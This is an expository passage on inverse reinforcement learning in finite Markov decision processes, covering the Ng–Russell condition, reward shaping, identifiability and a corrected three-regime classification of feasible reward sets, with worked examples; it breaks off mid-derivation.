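# Well-posedness of inverse reinforcement learning in finite Markov decision processes

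## Markov decision processes and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward an agent pursues from its observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The literature calls the observed agent the expert, on the assumption that it acts well by its own standard. The expert may be a commuter, a laboratory animal or a person guiding a robot arm.

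Part of the motivation is practical, since people can often demonstrate a task that they cannot put into a formula. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the field and its counterpart in economics, repeats the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. It also describes what may be the largest published application, a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model's recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

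The other motivation is prediction. Copying the expert's behaviour state by state reproduces it in the same environment without any need for a reward, but fails when the environment changes. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data give almost no guide to the effects of a lower tax. Economists therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences and computed what people with those preferences would do under other tax rates. Such a forecast may be wrong if the estimated preferences fit past behaviour but are not the true ones, so it matters whether behaviour determines the reward. Mathematicians can answer that question most completely for finite Markov decision processes.

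### Finite Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world that responds partly at random. The finite version consists of:

- a set of n states in which the world can be;
- a set of k actions from which the agent chooses at each step;
- transition probabilities P_a(i, j), the chance that the world moves from state i to state j when the agent takes action a;
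- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay;
- a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step.

The word "Markov" refers to the third item, because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. For each action a, these probabilities form an n × n matrix P_a, whose rows each sum to 1. P_a(i) is row i of this matrix. The reward may depend on the state alone, written R(i), or on the state and the action, written r(i, a). This choice matters more than it seems to, and the derivation below starts with state-only rewards.

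A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy prescribes one action in each state, while a randomised policy prescribes probabilities. (Economists use "policy" for a government measure such as a tax, and call this object a decision rule.) The value function V of a policy gives, for each starting state, the total reward that an agent following the policy can expect, with each later reward discounted:

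V(i) = expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, starting from s₀ = i.

The Q-function gives the value of a single departure. Q(i, a) is what the agent can expect if it takes action a now, in state i, and follows the policy from the next step on:

Q(i, a) = R(i) + γ P_a(i) V,

where P_a(i) V is the average of V over the states that may come next. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy, and at least one of its optimal policies is deterministic.

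The smallest useful example has two rooms. The agent can "go left" or "go right", and each move always succeeds. Each step in the right room gives a reward of 1, each step in the left room gives 0, and γ = 0.9. Always going right has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from the right room and 9 from the left. Going left once and then always right has a value of only 9.1 and 8.1, respectively, so always going right is optimal.

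### The inverse problem and its origins

In the inverse problem, the observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the expert's policy, but not the reward. The observer assumes that the policy is optimal and tries to find the reward. A reward is compatible if the expert's policy is optimal under it, and the feasible reward set contains all compatible rewards. In the two-room example, the observer sees an agent go right in both rooms and has to infer the reward in each.

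Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse problem to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on control theory. Kalman studied linear systems whose controllers minimise a quadratic cost, and asked for all the costs under which a given control law is optimal. He found a necessary and sufficient condition for that case. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. Keeney and Raiffa (1976) worked on recovering preferences from choices with immediate outcomes, and Sargent (1978) worked on a dynamic version, using labour demand over time as evidence.

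Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), where he recognised that behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Russell, characterised the set of feasible rewards for a finite Markov decision process, and most of the theory still starts from that characterisation. Ng and Russell wanted to teach machines skills by demonstration and to discover what natural systems, such as animals, are optimising.

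### The Ng–Russell condition

Suppose that the expert's policy is deterministic and that the reward depends only on the state. The observer can number the actions separately in each state so that the expert's action is always a1. This loses no generality, because it only swaps rows between the transition matrices. P_a1 is then the transition matrix under the expert's policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) gives the three-step derivation line by line.

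The first step expresses the expert's value function in terms of the unknown reward. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. With R and V as columns of n numbers, that is

V = R + γ P_a1 V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is less than 1, which makes the series I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + … converge, and its sum is the inverse. (At γ = 1 the inverse does not exist, because I − P_a1 turns any column of equal numbers into zeros.) The series also gives the inverse a concrete meaning. Its entry in row i and column j is the discounted number of visits that the expert can expect to make to state j after starting in state i. In the two rooms the row for the left room is (1, 9): one visit to the left room, at the start, and then an unbroken stay in the right room, worth 9 visits after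 discounting. The row for the right room is (0, 10).

The second step compares actions. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, in every state i, no action a has a higher Q-value than a1:

R(i) + γ P_a1(i) V ≥ R(i) + γ P_a(i) V.

The agent receives R(i) whichever action it takes, so R(i) cancels. If γ > 0, dividing by γ leaves (P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) V ≥ 0. If γ = 0, only the reward for the current state counts, and no action can change it, so every policy is optimal.

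The third step substitutes the formula for V:

(P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every state i and every action a other than a1.

This is the Ng–Russell condition. Everything to the left of R comes from the environment and the expert's policy, and the unknown reward enters only as a multiplier. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the row of n numbers in front of R its own symbol, F, with the action and the state as indices. The constraint vector is thus

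F(a, i) = (P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_a1)^(-1),

and the condition becomes F(a, i) R ≥ 0 for all a and i.

Suppose the expert, in state i, takes action a once and then returns to its usual policy. Each entry of F(a, i) is the number of discounted visits, counted from the next step, that the expert would have gained in one particular state by playing a1 instead. Multiplying F(a, i) by R gives the resulting gain in discounted reward, and the condition holds if this gain is nonnegative. In the two rooms, going right instead of left changes the next state from left to right, so F is (0, 10) − (1, 9) = (−1, 1) from either room, which means one fewer visit to the left room and one more to the right. The condition reduces to R(right) ≥ R(left), so an observer who watches the agent go right forever learns only that the reward in the right room is at least as large as the reward in the left.

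The entries of F(a, i) sum to zero because changing an action shifts discounted visits between states without changing their total, 1/(1 − γ). A reward that is equal in all states therefore passes every test with equality, for any expert. Such a reward is degenerate because it makes every policy optimal.

With n states and k actions there are n(k − 1) inequalities in n unknowns. Zhu and colleagues use a 16-by-16 grid with five actions (four directions and staying put), which gives 1,024 inequalities in 256 unknown rewards. The inequalities are all linear, so a computer can search the feasible reward set efficiently even when it is large. Ng and Russell used a linear program to pick one reward from that set.

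The condition is necessary and sufficient. Necessity is easier to prove. If one inequality fails, then in some state i the expert would do better by taking a once and then returning to a1, so always playing a1 cannot be optimal.

Sufficiency is less obvious, because the inequalities only rule out single departures, and a clever combination of several might still beat the expert. Richard Bellman's equation for the optimal value function closes that gap. It says that the value of a state equals the highest Q-value available there:

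V(i) = max over a of [R(i) + γ P_a(i) V].

Only one function V satisfies this equation. Applying the right-hand side to any two candidates multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ < 1, but two distinct solutions would stay the same distance apart. If all the Ng–Russell inequalities hold, the expert's value function satisfies the equation, so it is the optimal value function and no plan of any length can beat always playing a1.

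If the inequalities are strict, so that F(a, i) R > 0 for every a and i, then a1 is the only action with the highest Q-value in any state, and always playing a1 is the only optimal policy. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the converse also holds. If the inequalities hold but F(a, i) R = 0 for some a and i, the expert could play a in state i and lose nothing, so a second optimal policy exists. Such a reward is consistent with the expert's behaviour but does not explain why the expert chose it over the alternatives.

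The same derivation works for a reward that depends on the action, except that the immediate reward no longer cancels. If r_a1 is the column of rewards that the expert actually collects, the condition becomes

r(i, a1) − r(i, a) + γ F(a, i) r_a1 ≥ 0.

The number of inequalities is still n(k − 1), but the number of unknowns has grown from n to nk. As Cao and colleagues point out, the observer can satisfy every inequality by assigning a positive reward to the actions the expert takes and zero to all others. This construction works for any deterministic behaviour, and the resulting reward adds no information about the expert's goals beyond the list of actions.

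### Hadamard's criteria

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard proposed three requirements that a problem should meet before anyone can expect to solve it reliably. A solution should exist, be unique, and change continuously with the data. Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if it meets all three and ill-posed otherwise. Inverse problems are often ill-posed. The standard example is heat flow in a metal bar. The bar's later temperature follows stably from its earlier temperature, but in computing the earlier temperature from the later one, tiny measurement errors produce large errors in the result.

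For a finite Markov decision process and an expert's policy, well-posedness has three requirements. Existence requires that some non-degenerate reward make the expert's policy optimal. Uniqueness requires that all such rewards be the same, apart from differences the observer has agreed to ignore, such as the unit of measurement. Continuity requires that a small change in the transition probabilities or the expert's policy cause only a small change in the recovered reward.

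Whether an inverse problem is well-posed depends partly on which rewards the observer admits. If rewards may depend on the action, a solution always exists, because the observer can choose a reward function that rewards whatever the expert does, and only uniqueness and stability are in doubt. If rewards may depend only on the state, a solution may not exist either.

### What the observer has to estimate

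Hadamard's third requirement matters mainly because the data are inexact. The condition assumes that the transition probabilities and the expert's policy are known, but in practice an observer usually has to estimate both from a finite record of states and actions. Ng and Russell already described the case of a policy "known only through a finite set of observed trajectories" as more realistic.

The simplest way to estimate the policy and the transition probabilities is to count. The observer estimates the probability that the expert takes action a in state i by dividing the number of times the expert took a in i by the number of times the expert was in i. The estimated probability of moving from i to j under a is the fraction of the times the expert took a in i that led to j. Cao and colleagues note that both estimates converge to the true values if every state-action pair keeps recurring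 in the record. In a finite record both contain errors, and successive entries are not independent draws, because each state depends on the one before. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats that dependence for experts who choose partly at random.

If an expert always plays a1, the observer cannot estimate P_a from counts for any other action a, because the record contains no instance of it. But F(a, i) contains the row P_a(i), so the observer cannot write down any of the inequalities without it. In the two rooms, watching an agent that only goes right gives no evidence of what "go left" would do. The observer must get the missing probabilities elsewhere, perhaps from a physical model, experiments or the records of other agents.

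Errors in the expert's own transitions have a different effect because P_a1 appears in both factors of F(a, i). They distort both the comparison of next states and the inverse matrix, which carries them into all later discounted steps. An observer who estimates transitions from counts therefore solves the inequalities for an estimated vector, which Komanduru and Honorio denote F̂. A reward that satisfies those inequalities may violate the true ones.

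## Degenerate rewards and what it means to identify a reward

Two kinds of reward fit any deterministic expert without explaining its behaviour. The constant reward is degenerate. The copying reward, which is positive for the expert's own actions and zero for all others, is not degenerate, because it makes the expert's policy strictly better than any other.

To exclude such solutions, an observer has to decide what counts as having found the reward. Researchers use "identifiable" in three senses. Two are Hadamard's requirements that a solution exist and that it be unique, where uniqueness depends on which differences between rewards the observer ignores. In the third sense, the observer knows enough to predict what the expert would do in another environment, where the same actions have different consequences.

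Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument against the forecasting models of the time, which was that people adapt their decision rules when a government changes its policy.

Uniqueness does not guarantee prediction, because two rewards can be equivalent in one environment and differ in another.

### Which rewards count as the same

The narrowest useful rule ignores only the unit and the zero point, as when converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If c is positive, replacing r by c·r + b changes the value of every policy from V to c·V + b/(1 − γ). All comparisons between policies come out as before, in every environment and at every discount factor. (Adding a constant is harmless only because the process never ends. If the agent could end it, a bonus for every step would be a reason to carry on.)

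Potential shaping permits larger changes. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 as a way of giving a learning algorithm hints. Extra rewards for progress can speed up learning, but careless ones lead the algorithm to pursue the hints instead of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that the hints are safe if they come from a potential, which is a function Φ that assigns a number to each state. The shaped reward is

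r′(i, a) = r(i, a) + Φ(i) − γ P_a(i) Φ,

where P_a(i) Φ is the average of Φ over the states that may come next. (Ng, Harada and Russell write Φ with the opposite sign, which makes no difference because Φ is arbitrary.)

To prove this, suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. On average, shaping adds Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) at the first step and, after discounting, γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂) at the second. Over all steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the leftover term γᵗΦ(s_t) shrinks to zero, so only Φ(s₀) remains. Shaping therefore raises the value of every policy from s₀ by Φ(s₀). This amount does not depend on the policy, so the differences in value between policies stay the same, and so do the optimal policies.

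The earlier two-room example shows how much shaping can change a reward's appearance. The table uses γ = 0.9 and a potential of 20 in the left room and 0 in the right.

| Reward | Left room, "go left" | Left room, "go right" | Right room, "go left" | Right room, "go right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaping term | 2 | 20 | −18 | 0 |
| True reward plus shaping term | 2 | 20 | −17 | 1 |
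| Copying reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The shaping term is itself a degenerate reward, although it seems to strongly favour going right. An agent that stays in the left room collects 2 at every step, for a discounted total of 20. An agent that moves right and stays there collects 20 at once and nothing afterwards. An agent that goes back left receives −18 and reaches a room worth 20 one step later, which is 18 after discounting, so the total is 0. Every policy is worth 20 from the left room and 0 from the right. A degenerate reward therefore need not be constant, and an observer cannot always recognise one by looking at the numbers.

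*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if shaping and positive scaling turn one into the other. Adding a constant to the reward is shaping with the same potential in every state. The theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, which need one more transformation, described later.

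Under a wider rule, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal actions in every state of this one environment. With a single state and three actions, the rewards 2, 1, 0 and 2, 0, 1 have the same best action but rank the other two in opposite orders, so they are equivalent under this rule but not under the previous one.

Compatibility with the same expert is a still broader relation between rewards, and it is not an equivalence relation because it is not transitive. A constant reward shares an optimal policy with every other reward, but two of those other rewards need not share one with each other.

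### The feasible reward set in explicit form

For rewards that depend on the state and the action, a formula generates the whole feasible reward set. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, proved that a reward is compatible with the expert's policy exactly when it has the form

r(i, a) = V(i) − γ P_a(i) V − A(i, a),

where V is any function of the state, A(i, a) is 0 for the actions that the expert plays, and A(i, a) is at least 0 for all others.

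To put a given compatible reward into this form, let V be the expert's value function and let A(i, a) = V(i) − Q(i, a), the loss from playing a once in state i and then following the expert's policy. If the expert is optimal, this loss is zero for the actions it plays and nonnegative for the rest.

Conversely, suppose r is built from some V and A that meet the requirements. Then the Q-value r(i, a) + γ P_a(i) V equals V(i) − A(i, a). Its maximum over the actions is V(i), and the expert's actions attain it. So V satisfies Bellman's equation, and because that equation has only one solution, V is the optimal value function and the expert's policy is optimal.

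The environment affects only the first part, V(i) − γ P_a(i) V, and the expert's policy affects only A. The first part is a shaping of the zero reward. Every action is optimal in every state exactly when A is 0 everywhere, so the degenerate rewards are the shapings of zero. If the expert plays one action in each state and A is strictly positive for every other action, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

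With n states and k actions, V contributes n numbers, which may be positive or negative. For a deterministic expert, A contributes n(k − 1) numbers, which may not be negative. The total is nk, the number of entries in the reward, and each compatible reward corresponds to exactly one choice of V and A. The 16-by-16 grid with five actions has 1,280 entries in its state-action reward. Observing the expert's complete policy leaves the 256 numbers in V free and requires only that the 1,024 in A not be negative.

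Each additional action that a randomising expert plays sets one more entry of A to zero. If the observer assumes the expert's choices are exactly optimal, an expert that plays every action in every state is compatible only with degenerate rewards. It matters only whether the expert plays an action at all, not with what probability, because an optimal agent gives positive probability only to optimal actions. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) makes this point for tasks of fixed length.

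### Testing the copying reward

The formula gives the copying reward when V is 1/(1 − γ) in every state and A is 1 for every action that the expert does not play. An agent with this reward has no preference among states and cares only about which action it takes.

If a reward gives 1 for every action the expert takes and at most 1 for any other action, the expert's policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. The existence of a state-action reward that makes the expert optimal is therefore no evidence that the observer has understood anything.

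Uniqueness also does not always exclude the copying reward. In the two rooms, dividing the true reward by 0.9 and then shaping it with a potential of 0 in the left room and −10/9 in the right room gives the copying reward, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. This is partly a coincidence, since a wrong move reduces the discounted return by 0.9 in both rooms. When some mistakes reduce it more than others, the copying reward still has the right optimal policy but generally ranks other policies wrongly.

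The difference appears when the environment changes. Suppose someone swaps the two controls, so that "go right" now leads to the left room and "go left" to the right room. An agent that wants to be in the right room will switch to "go left" and lose nothing. An agent with the copying reward will keep pressing "go right" and spend the rest of its time in the left room, where the true reward is 0. Because the copying reward makes the same policy optimal in every environment, using it to predict behavior gives the same results as imitating the expert without inferring a reward.

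The shaped reward in the table fails in the same way, although it was guaranteed to have the correct optimal policies in the original rooms. With the controls swapped, pressing "go right" in the left room keeps the agent there and gives a reward of 20 at every step. The shaping terms cancel in the proof because the agent moves according to the transition probabilities used to compute them. Swapping the controls changes those probabilities, so the terms no longer cancel.

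A different discount factor causes a similar problem. At γ = 0.99 and with the original controls, staying in the left room is worth 200 under the shaped reward, and moving to the right room is worth 119. Under the true reward, an agent prefers the right room at any positive discount factor.

Metelli and colleagues wanted to use recovered rewards in a new environment, so they had to deal with this problem. They did so by assuming that every reward compatible with the expert's policy in the original environment is also compatible with the policy the expert would play in the new one. They assume this because an observer who sees the expert play an action learns that the action is optimal, but not how much worse the other actions are.

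This is a very strong assumption. For the deterministic expert that Metelli and colleagues analyse, the copying reward is one of the compatible rewards, and it makes the original policy the only optimal one in every environment. So the assumption can hold only if the expert would behave identically in both environments, in which case the observer could have just copied the expert. They consider the assumption unavoidable in their setting, but say it could be avoided by changing the setting, either by observing the expert in several environments or by assuming that the expert randomises with probabilities that depend on the Q-values.

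### Restricting the reward to states

Another way to exclude the copying reward is to admit only rewards that depend on the state. In the explicit formula, r(i, a) must then be the same number for every action, which forces

A(i, a) = γ (P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) V.

With state-only rewards, the observer cannot choose A separately from V. There are n unknowns instead of nk, and the requirement that A be nonnegative is the Ng–Russell condition again. All n(k − 1) inequalities constrain the same n numbers and may conflict, whereas with state-action rewards the observer can satisfy each inequality separately by choosing its entry of A.

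They do conflict for an agent that changes rooms at every step. In the left room this agent goes right instead of staying, and the constraint vector is about (−0.53, 0.53), which requires R(right) ≥ R(left). In the right room it goes left instead of staying, which requires R(left) ≥ R(right). Only a constant reward satisfies both. If the agent preferred one of the rooms, it would stay there, so no non-degenerate state-only reward is compatible with its behaviour. A non-degenerate state-action reward can be, and the copying reward may even be the true one if the agent is a watchman whose job is to keep moving between the rooms.

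A solution may not exist, which can be useful because the data can then refute the hypothesis that the agent cares only about where it is. The restriction can also make the solution far more informative. For the agent that always goes right, the condition was R(right) ≥ R(left). With only two states, every non-constant reward that satisfies it is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant. The non-constant solution is therefore unique under the narrowest rule, and this carries over to the rooms with swapped controls. Environments with more states rarely determine the reward this precisely.

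The restriction to state-only rewards must hold for the expert's actual reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a modeller can always rewrite a task with more general rewards as one with state-only rewards by adding auxiliary states. In the watchman's case, these might record whether he has just arrived. But an observer may have no data on auxiliary states. Allowing only state rewards then assumes that the expert cares only about the observed states, which may not be justified.

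### Which ambiguities matter for which use

How precisely an observer must identify the reward depends on what the observer will use it for. Skalse and Abate distinguish between teaching a machine to imitate a skill and finding out what a person is trying to achieve. The inferred reward has to match the person's real intentions only for the second purpose, since for imitation it is enough that the reward helps the machine imitate the skill.

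Skalse and colleagues turn this into a precise test. They define the ambiguity of a data source as the partition of all rewards into groups whose members would produce the same data. A use of the reward tolerates this ambiguity if all the rewards within each group lead to the same result, in which case the observer does not need to resolve it.

If the observer wants a policy that is optimal in the same environment, data from an expert that takes every optimal action, including ties, are sufficient, because they determine the reward up to changes that preserve the optimal actions. Skalse and Abate show that when the expert takes only one of several equally good actions, its behaviour does not always determine even the set of optimal actions. For example, a constant reward fits any deterministic expert but makes every action optimal.

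Ranking all policies is more demanding than identifying the optimal ones. The ranking matters when a learning algorithm falls short of the optimum and the observer has to compare imperfect policies. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour does not in general determine the ranking, except when there is only one state and two actions. They expect the error to be large in typical cases, since rewards with the same optimal policies can rank the others very differently.

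Experts that choose noisily give the observer more information. If an expert plays every action, but plays better actions more often by a known rule, its probabilities determine A, which is how much worse each action is, and only V remains free. Cao and colleagues reach the same result by subtracting the policy's n(k − 1) independent numbers from the reward's nk, which leaves n. The remaining ambiguity is potential shaping, which changes no ranking, so the observer can safely use the recovered reward in the same environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward is also free to vary in situations that the expert meets with probability zero. All of these results depend on having the right rule for how the expert errs.

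None of these guarantees holds when the environment changes, at least when the reward may depend on the next state as well. The reason is the additional transformation in Skalse and Abate's theorem, which changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps their average the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and either outcome gives a reward of 1. Rewards of 10,001 and −9,999 have the same average, so no behaviour in this environment can distinguish them from the original rewards. If the probabilities shift to 51% and 49%, the average of the original rewards is still 1, but the average of the others becomes 201. More extreme rewards would shift it further.

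Skalse and Abate measure the effect with a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers is misleading here, because a tiny reward and its negative are close together as numbers but rank all policies in opposite orders. Under their measure, rewards that rank all policies alike are at distance 0, and a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by pursuing one reward instead of the other. They prove that if two environments have different transition probabilities, even in a single state, then rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour in one can be at distance 1 in the other. The same holds for any change of discount factor, however small, unless actions have no influence on what happens next.

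These are worst cases over all compatible rewards. The particular reward an algorithm picks may still succeed, depending on how the algorithm chooses among rewards that the data cannot distinguish. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest result on changed transitions relies on rewards that depend on the next state. For rewards of the form r(i, a), the averaging transformation has no effect.

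As the swapped controls showed, shaping remains, but its effects are more limited. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), noisy experts in one environment determine the reward up to a subspace specific to that environment, and the recovered reward transfers only to environments whose subspace overlaps sufficiently with that one. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which a reward recovered from a single expert transfers when the transition probabilities change slightly. For arbitrary changes, its guarantee requires at least two experts with the same reward, observed in sufficiently different environments.

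## The three regimes of a finite inverse problem

When rewards depend only on the state, the Ng–Russell inequalities may conflict, as they did for the watchman. Komanduru and Honorio studied this possible conflict geometrically and sorted all finite inverse problems into three regimes. Their printed classification contains a mistake about constant rewards, but once corrected, it shows which problems have a solution, which have only one, and which switch regimes when the data change slightly.

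### Rewards as hyperplanes

A constraint vector F(a, i) and a state-only reward R are both lists of n numbers, so each is a vector in n-dimensional space. Their product F(a, i) R is positive if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, zero if it is 90 degrees, and negative if it is larger. The vectors perpendicular to R form a hyperplane through the origin, which is a line if n = 2 and a plane if n = 3. R is compatible exactly when every constraint vector lies on the same side of this hyperplane as R or on the hyperplane itself. Doubling R leaves the hyperplane where it is, and replacing R by −R swaps the sides.

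Whether such a hyperplane exists depends on the convex hull of the constraint vectors, the set of all their weighted averages. For three points, the hull is the filled triangle with those points as corners.

Suppose first that the origin lies in the hull. Then some weighted average of the constraint vectors F(a, i) is zero. Multiplying it by any compatible R shows that the same weighted average of the products F(a, i) R is also zero. None of these products is negative, so each one with a positive weight must be zero. For any such pair (a, i), the expert could switch to action a in state i and lose nothing under any compatible reward, so no reward makes its policy strictly optimal.

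Now suppose the origin lies outside the hull, and let p be the point of the hull closest to the origin. Using p as the reward makes the expert's policy strictly optimal. If some constraint vector had an inner product with p smaller than the squared length of p, a short step from p towards that vector would stay inside the hull and end closer to the origin, which contradicts the choice of p. All the inner products are therefore at least the squared length of p, which is positive.

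Komanduru and Honorio distinguish three positions of the origin:

- In Regime 1 the origin is in the interior of the hull. No hyperplane has all the vectors on one side, and no nonzero reward is compatible.
- In Regime 2 the origin is on the boundary of the hull. Compatible rewards exist, but every one of their hyperplanes passes through at least one of the vectors, so the expert always has a second optimal policy.
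- In Regime 3 the origin is outside the hull. There are infinitely many compatible rewards, even after ignoring differences of scale, and some make the expert's policy strictly optimal.

They exclude the degenerate reward R = 0 and assume that no constraint vector is zero.

### An example with three states

Suppose there are three states and two actions. From any state, action a1 moves the agent to a state chosen uniformly at random. From state i, action a2 moves it to a state drawn from a probability distribution q_i. The expert always plays a1, and we want to know which rewards (R1, R2, R3) explain that.

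With two actions there is one constraint vector per state, F_i. Writing u for the uniform distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the definition gives

F_i = (u − q_i)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) = (u − q_i)(I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …).

Every row of P_a1 is u, so multiplying a list of numbers by P_a1 yields the sum of the list times u. The entries of u − q_i sum to zero, since both distributions sum to 1. All the terms after I therefore vanish, and

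F_i = u − q_i

for any discount factor. Playing a2 once affects only the next state, because the a1 that follows sends the agent to a random state from anywhere.

The condition F_i R ≥ 0 now means that the average of the three rewards is at least the expected reward under q_i. Always playing a1 is optimal when the expected reward from a2 is no higher than this average in any of the three states.

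As a first case, let a2 mean staying put, so that q1 = (1, 0, 0), q2 = (0, 1, 0) and q3 = (0, 0, 1). The constraint vectors are

F1 = (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), F2 = (1/3, −2/3, 1/3), F3 = (1/3, 1/3, −2/3),

and the condition is that no state has an above-average reward. Only three equal rewards satisfy it. The result makes sense, because an agent that preferred one state would stop jumping when it got there.

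### Correcting the classification

The three vectors in this case sum to zero, so the origin is the centre of their triangle. The case looks like Regime 1, but the nonzero reward (1, 1, 1) is compatible, which Regime 1 as printed rules out.

Each vector's entries sum to zero, so all three lie in the same plane through the origin. A flat triangle has no interior in three-dimensional space, so all of its points are on its boundary. By the printed definition, this problem is in Regime 2.

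The same thing happens in every finite Markov decision process, because the entries of F(a, i) always sum to zero. All the constraint vectors lie in one hyperplane, so their hull has no interior in n dimensions and Regime 1 as printed never occurs. Excluding R = 0 removes one constant reward and leaves all the others. Komanduru and Honorio's theorem that a nonzero compatible reward exists if and only if a suitable hyperplane does is true, but both always exist.

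As a result, the printed Regime 2 mixes two different kinds of problem. In one, only constant rewards are compatible, and the observer has learned that no state-only reward explains the expert. In the other, informative rewards exist but leave the expert with ties.

The remedy is to treat rewards that differ by a constant as the same reward, for example by subtracting a constant so that the last state has reward 0. The last entry of each constraint vector then has no effect on F(a, i) R, and the observer can drop it without losing information because it equals minus the sum of the others. Rewards and constraint vectors now both have n − 1 entries, and the hull can have an interior.

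Komanduru and Honorio later worked in this smaller space in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Differences between rows of transition matrices lie in the hyperplane of vectors that sum to zero, and they rotate that hyperplane into n − 1 dimensions to construct a family of hard test problems, in which the expert's action also leads to a uniformly random state. Rotating the hyperplane and dropping an entry are both reversible linear operations, so both preserve whether the origin is inside the hull, on its boundary or outside.

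The corrected classification, in n − 1 dimensions, depends on where the origin lies relative to the hull. In Regime 1 the origin is inside the hull, and only constant rewards are compatible. In Regime 2 it is on the boundary, and some non-constant rewards are compatible, but none makes the expert's policy strictly optimal. In Regime 3 it is outside, and the compatible rewards form a cone of full dimension, so some compatible reward remains compatible after any sufficiently small change.

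Regime 3 is the same in both versions. A constant reward gives F(a, i) R = 0, which is not strictly positive, so it is not a strict solution. Komanduru and Honorio's guarantees for their algorithm assume a strict solution, so they are unaffected.

With two states, only one dimension remains, and the constraint vectors become positive or negative numbers. For the agent that always goes right, both numbers are positive, so the problem is in Regime 3. For the watchman who changes rooms at every step, one is positive and the other is negative, so the problem is in Regime 1. Regime 2 requires at least three states, unless one of the constraint vectors is zero.

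The vector F(a, i) is zero exactly when action a has the same next-state probabilities as a1 in state i. This happens in any grid where walking into a wall leaves the agent in place. In a corner, for example, "up" and "left" may have the same effect. A state-only reward then cannot make one better than the other, so Regime 3 is impossible. The observer can avoid this by listing each distinct action only once in each state. If the observer estimates the two actions' next-state probabilities separately, the estimates will usually differ by chance, and the spurious difference adds a constraint on the reward.

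### How common the regimes are

The regime depends on the policy as well as the environment. In the world where the agent can jump or stay put, there are eight deterministic policies. Always jumping is in Regime 1, and so is never jumping, because an agent that preferred some states to others would leave the worst one. The other six policies are in Regime 3. Each stays in some states and jumps from the rest, so a reward of 1 where it stays and 0 elsewhere makes it strictly optimal.

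The proportion of six in eight agrees with a general formula by Wendel, restated in *Coverage processes on spheres and condition numbers for linear programming* (Bürgisser, Cucker and Lotz, 2007). The probability that N vectors pointing in independent random directions in d dimensions all lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin is 2^(1−N) times the sum of the binomial coefficients C(N − 1, j) for j from 0 to d − 1. For three vectors in two dimensions, this is (1 + 2)/4, or 3/4.

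With ten states and two actions there are ten vectors in nine dimensions, and the probability is 99.8%. With three actions there are 20 vectors, and the probability falls to 32%. The second figure is only a rough guide to real inverse problems, because the constraint vectors for one state are not independent: they all contain the same row of P_a1. But each additional action still adds n inequalities without adding an unknown.

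If an expert maximises a non-constant state-only reward, its inverse problem is never in Regime 1, because the expert's own reward is compatible. When an observer finds a problem in Regime 1, either the expert does not maximise such a reward or the observer's data are wrong.

### Moving one problem through all three regimes

In the second case of the three-state example, a2 depends on a number t:

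- q1 = (2/3 − t, 0, 1/3 + t)
- q2 = (0, 2/3 − t, 1/3 + t)
- q3 = (1/4, 1/4, 1/2)

From state 1, a2 never leads to state 2, and from state 2 it never leads to state 1. The number t says how much more likely a2 is than a1 to lead from either of these states to state 3, where a1 goes with probability 1/3. Subtracting each distribution from u gives

F1 = (−1/3 + t, 1/3, −t), F2 = (1/3, −1/3 + t, −t), F3 = (1/12, 1/12, −1/6).

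Setting R3 = 0 removes the third entries. After multiplying the first two inequalities by 3 and the last by 12, the conditions are

R2 ≥ (1 − 3t) R1,

R1 ≥ (1 − 3t) R2,

R1 + R2 ≥ 0.

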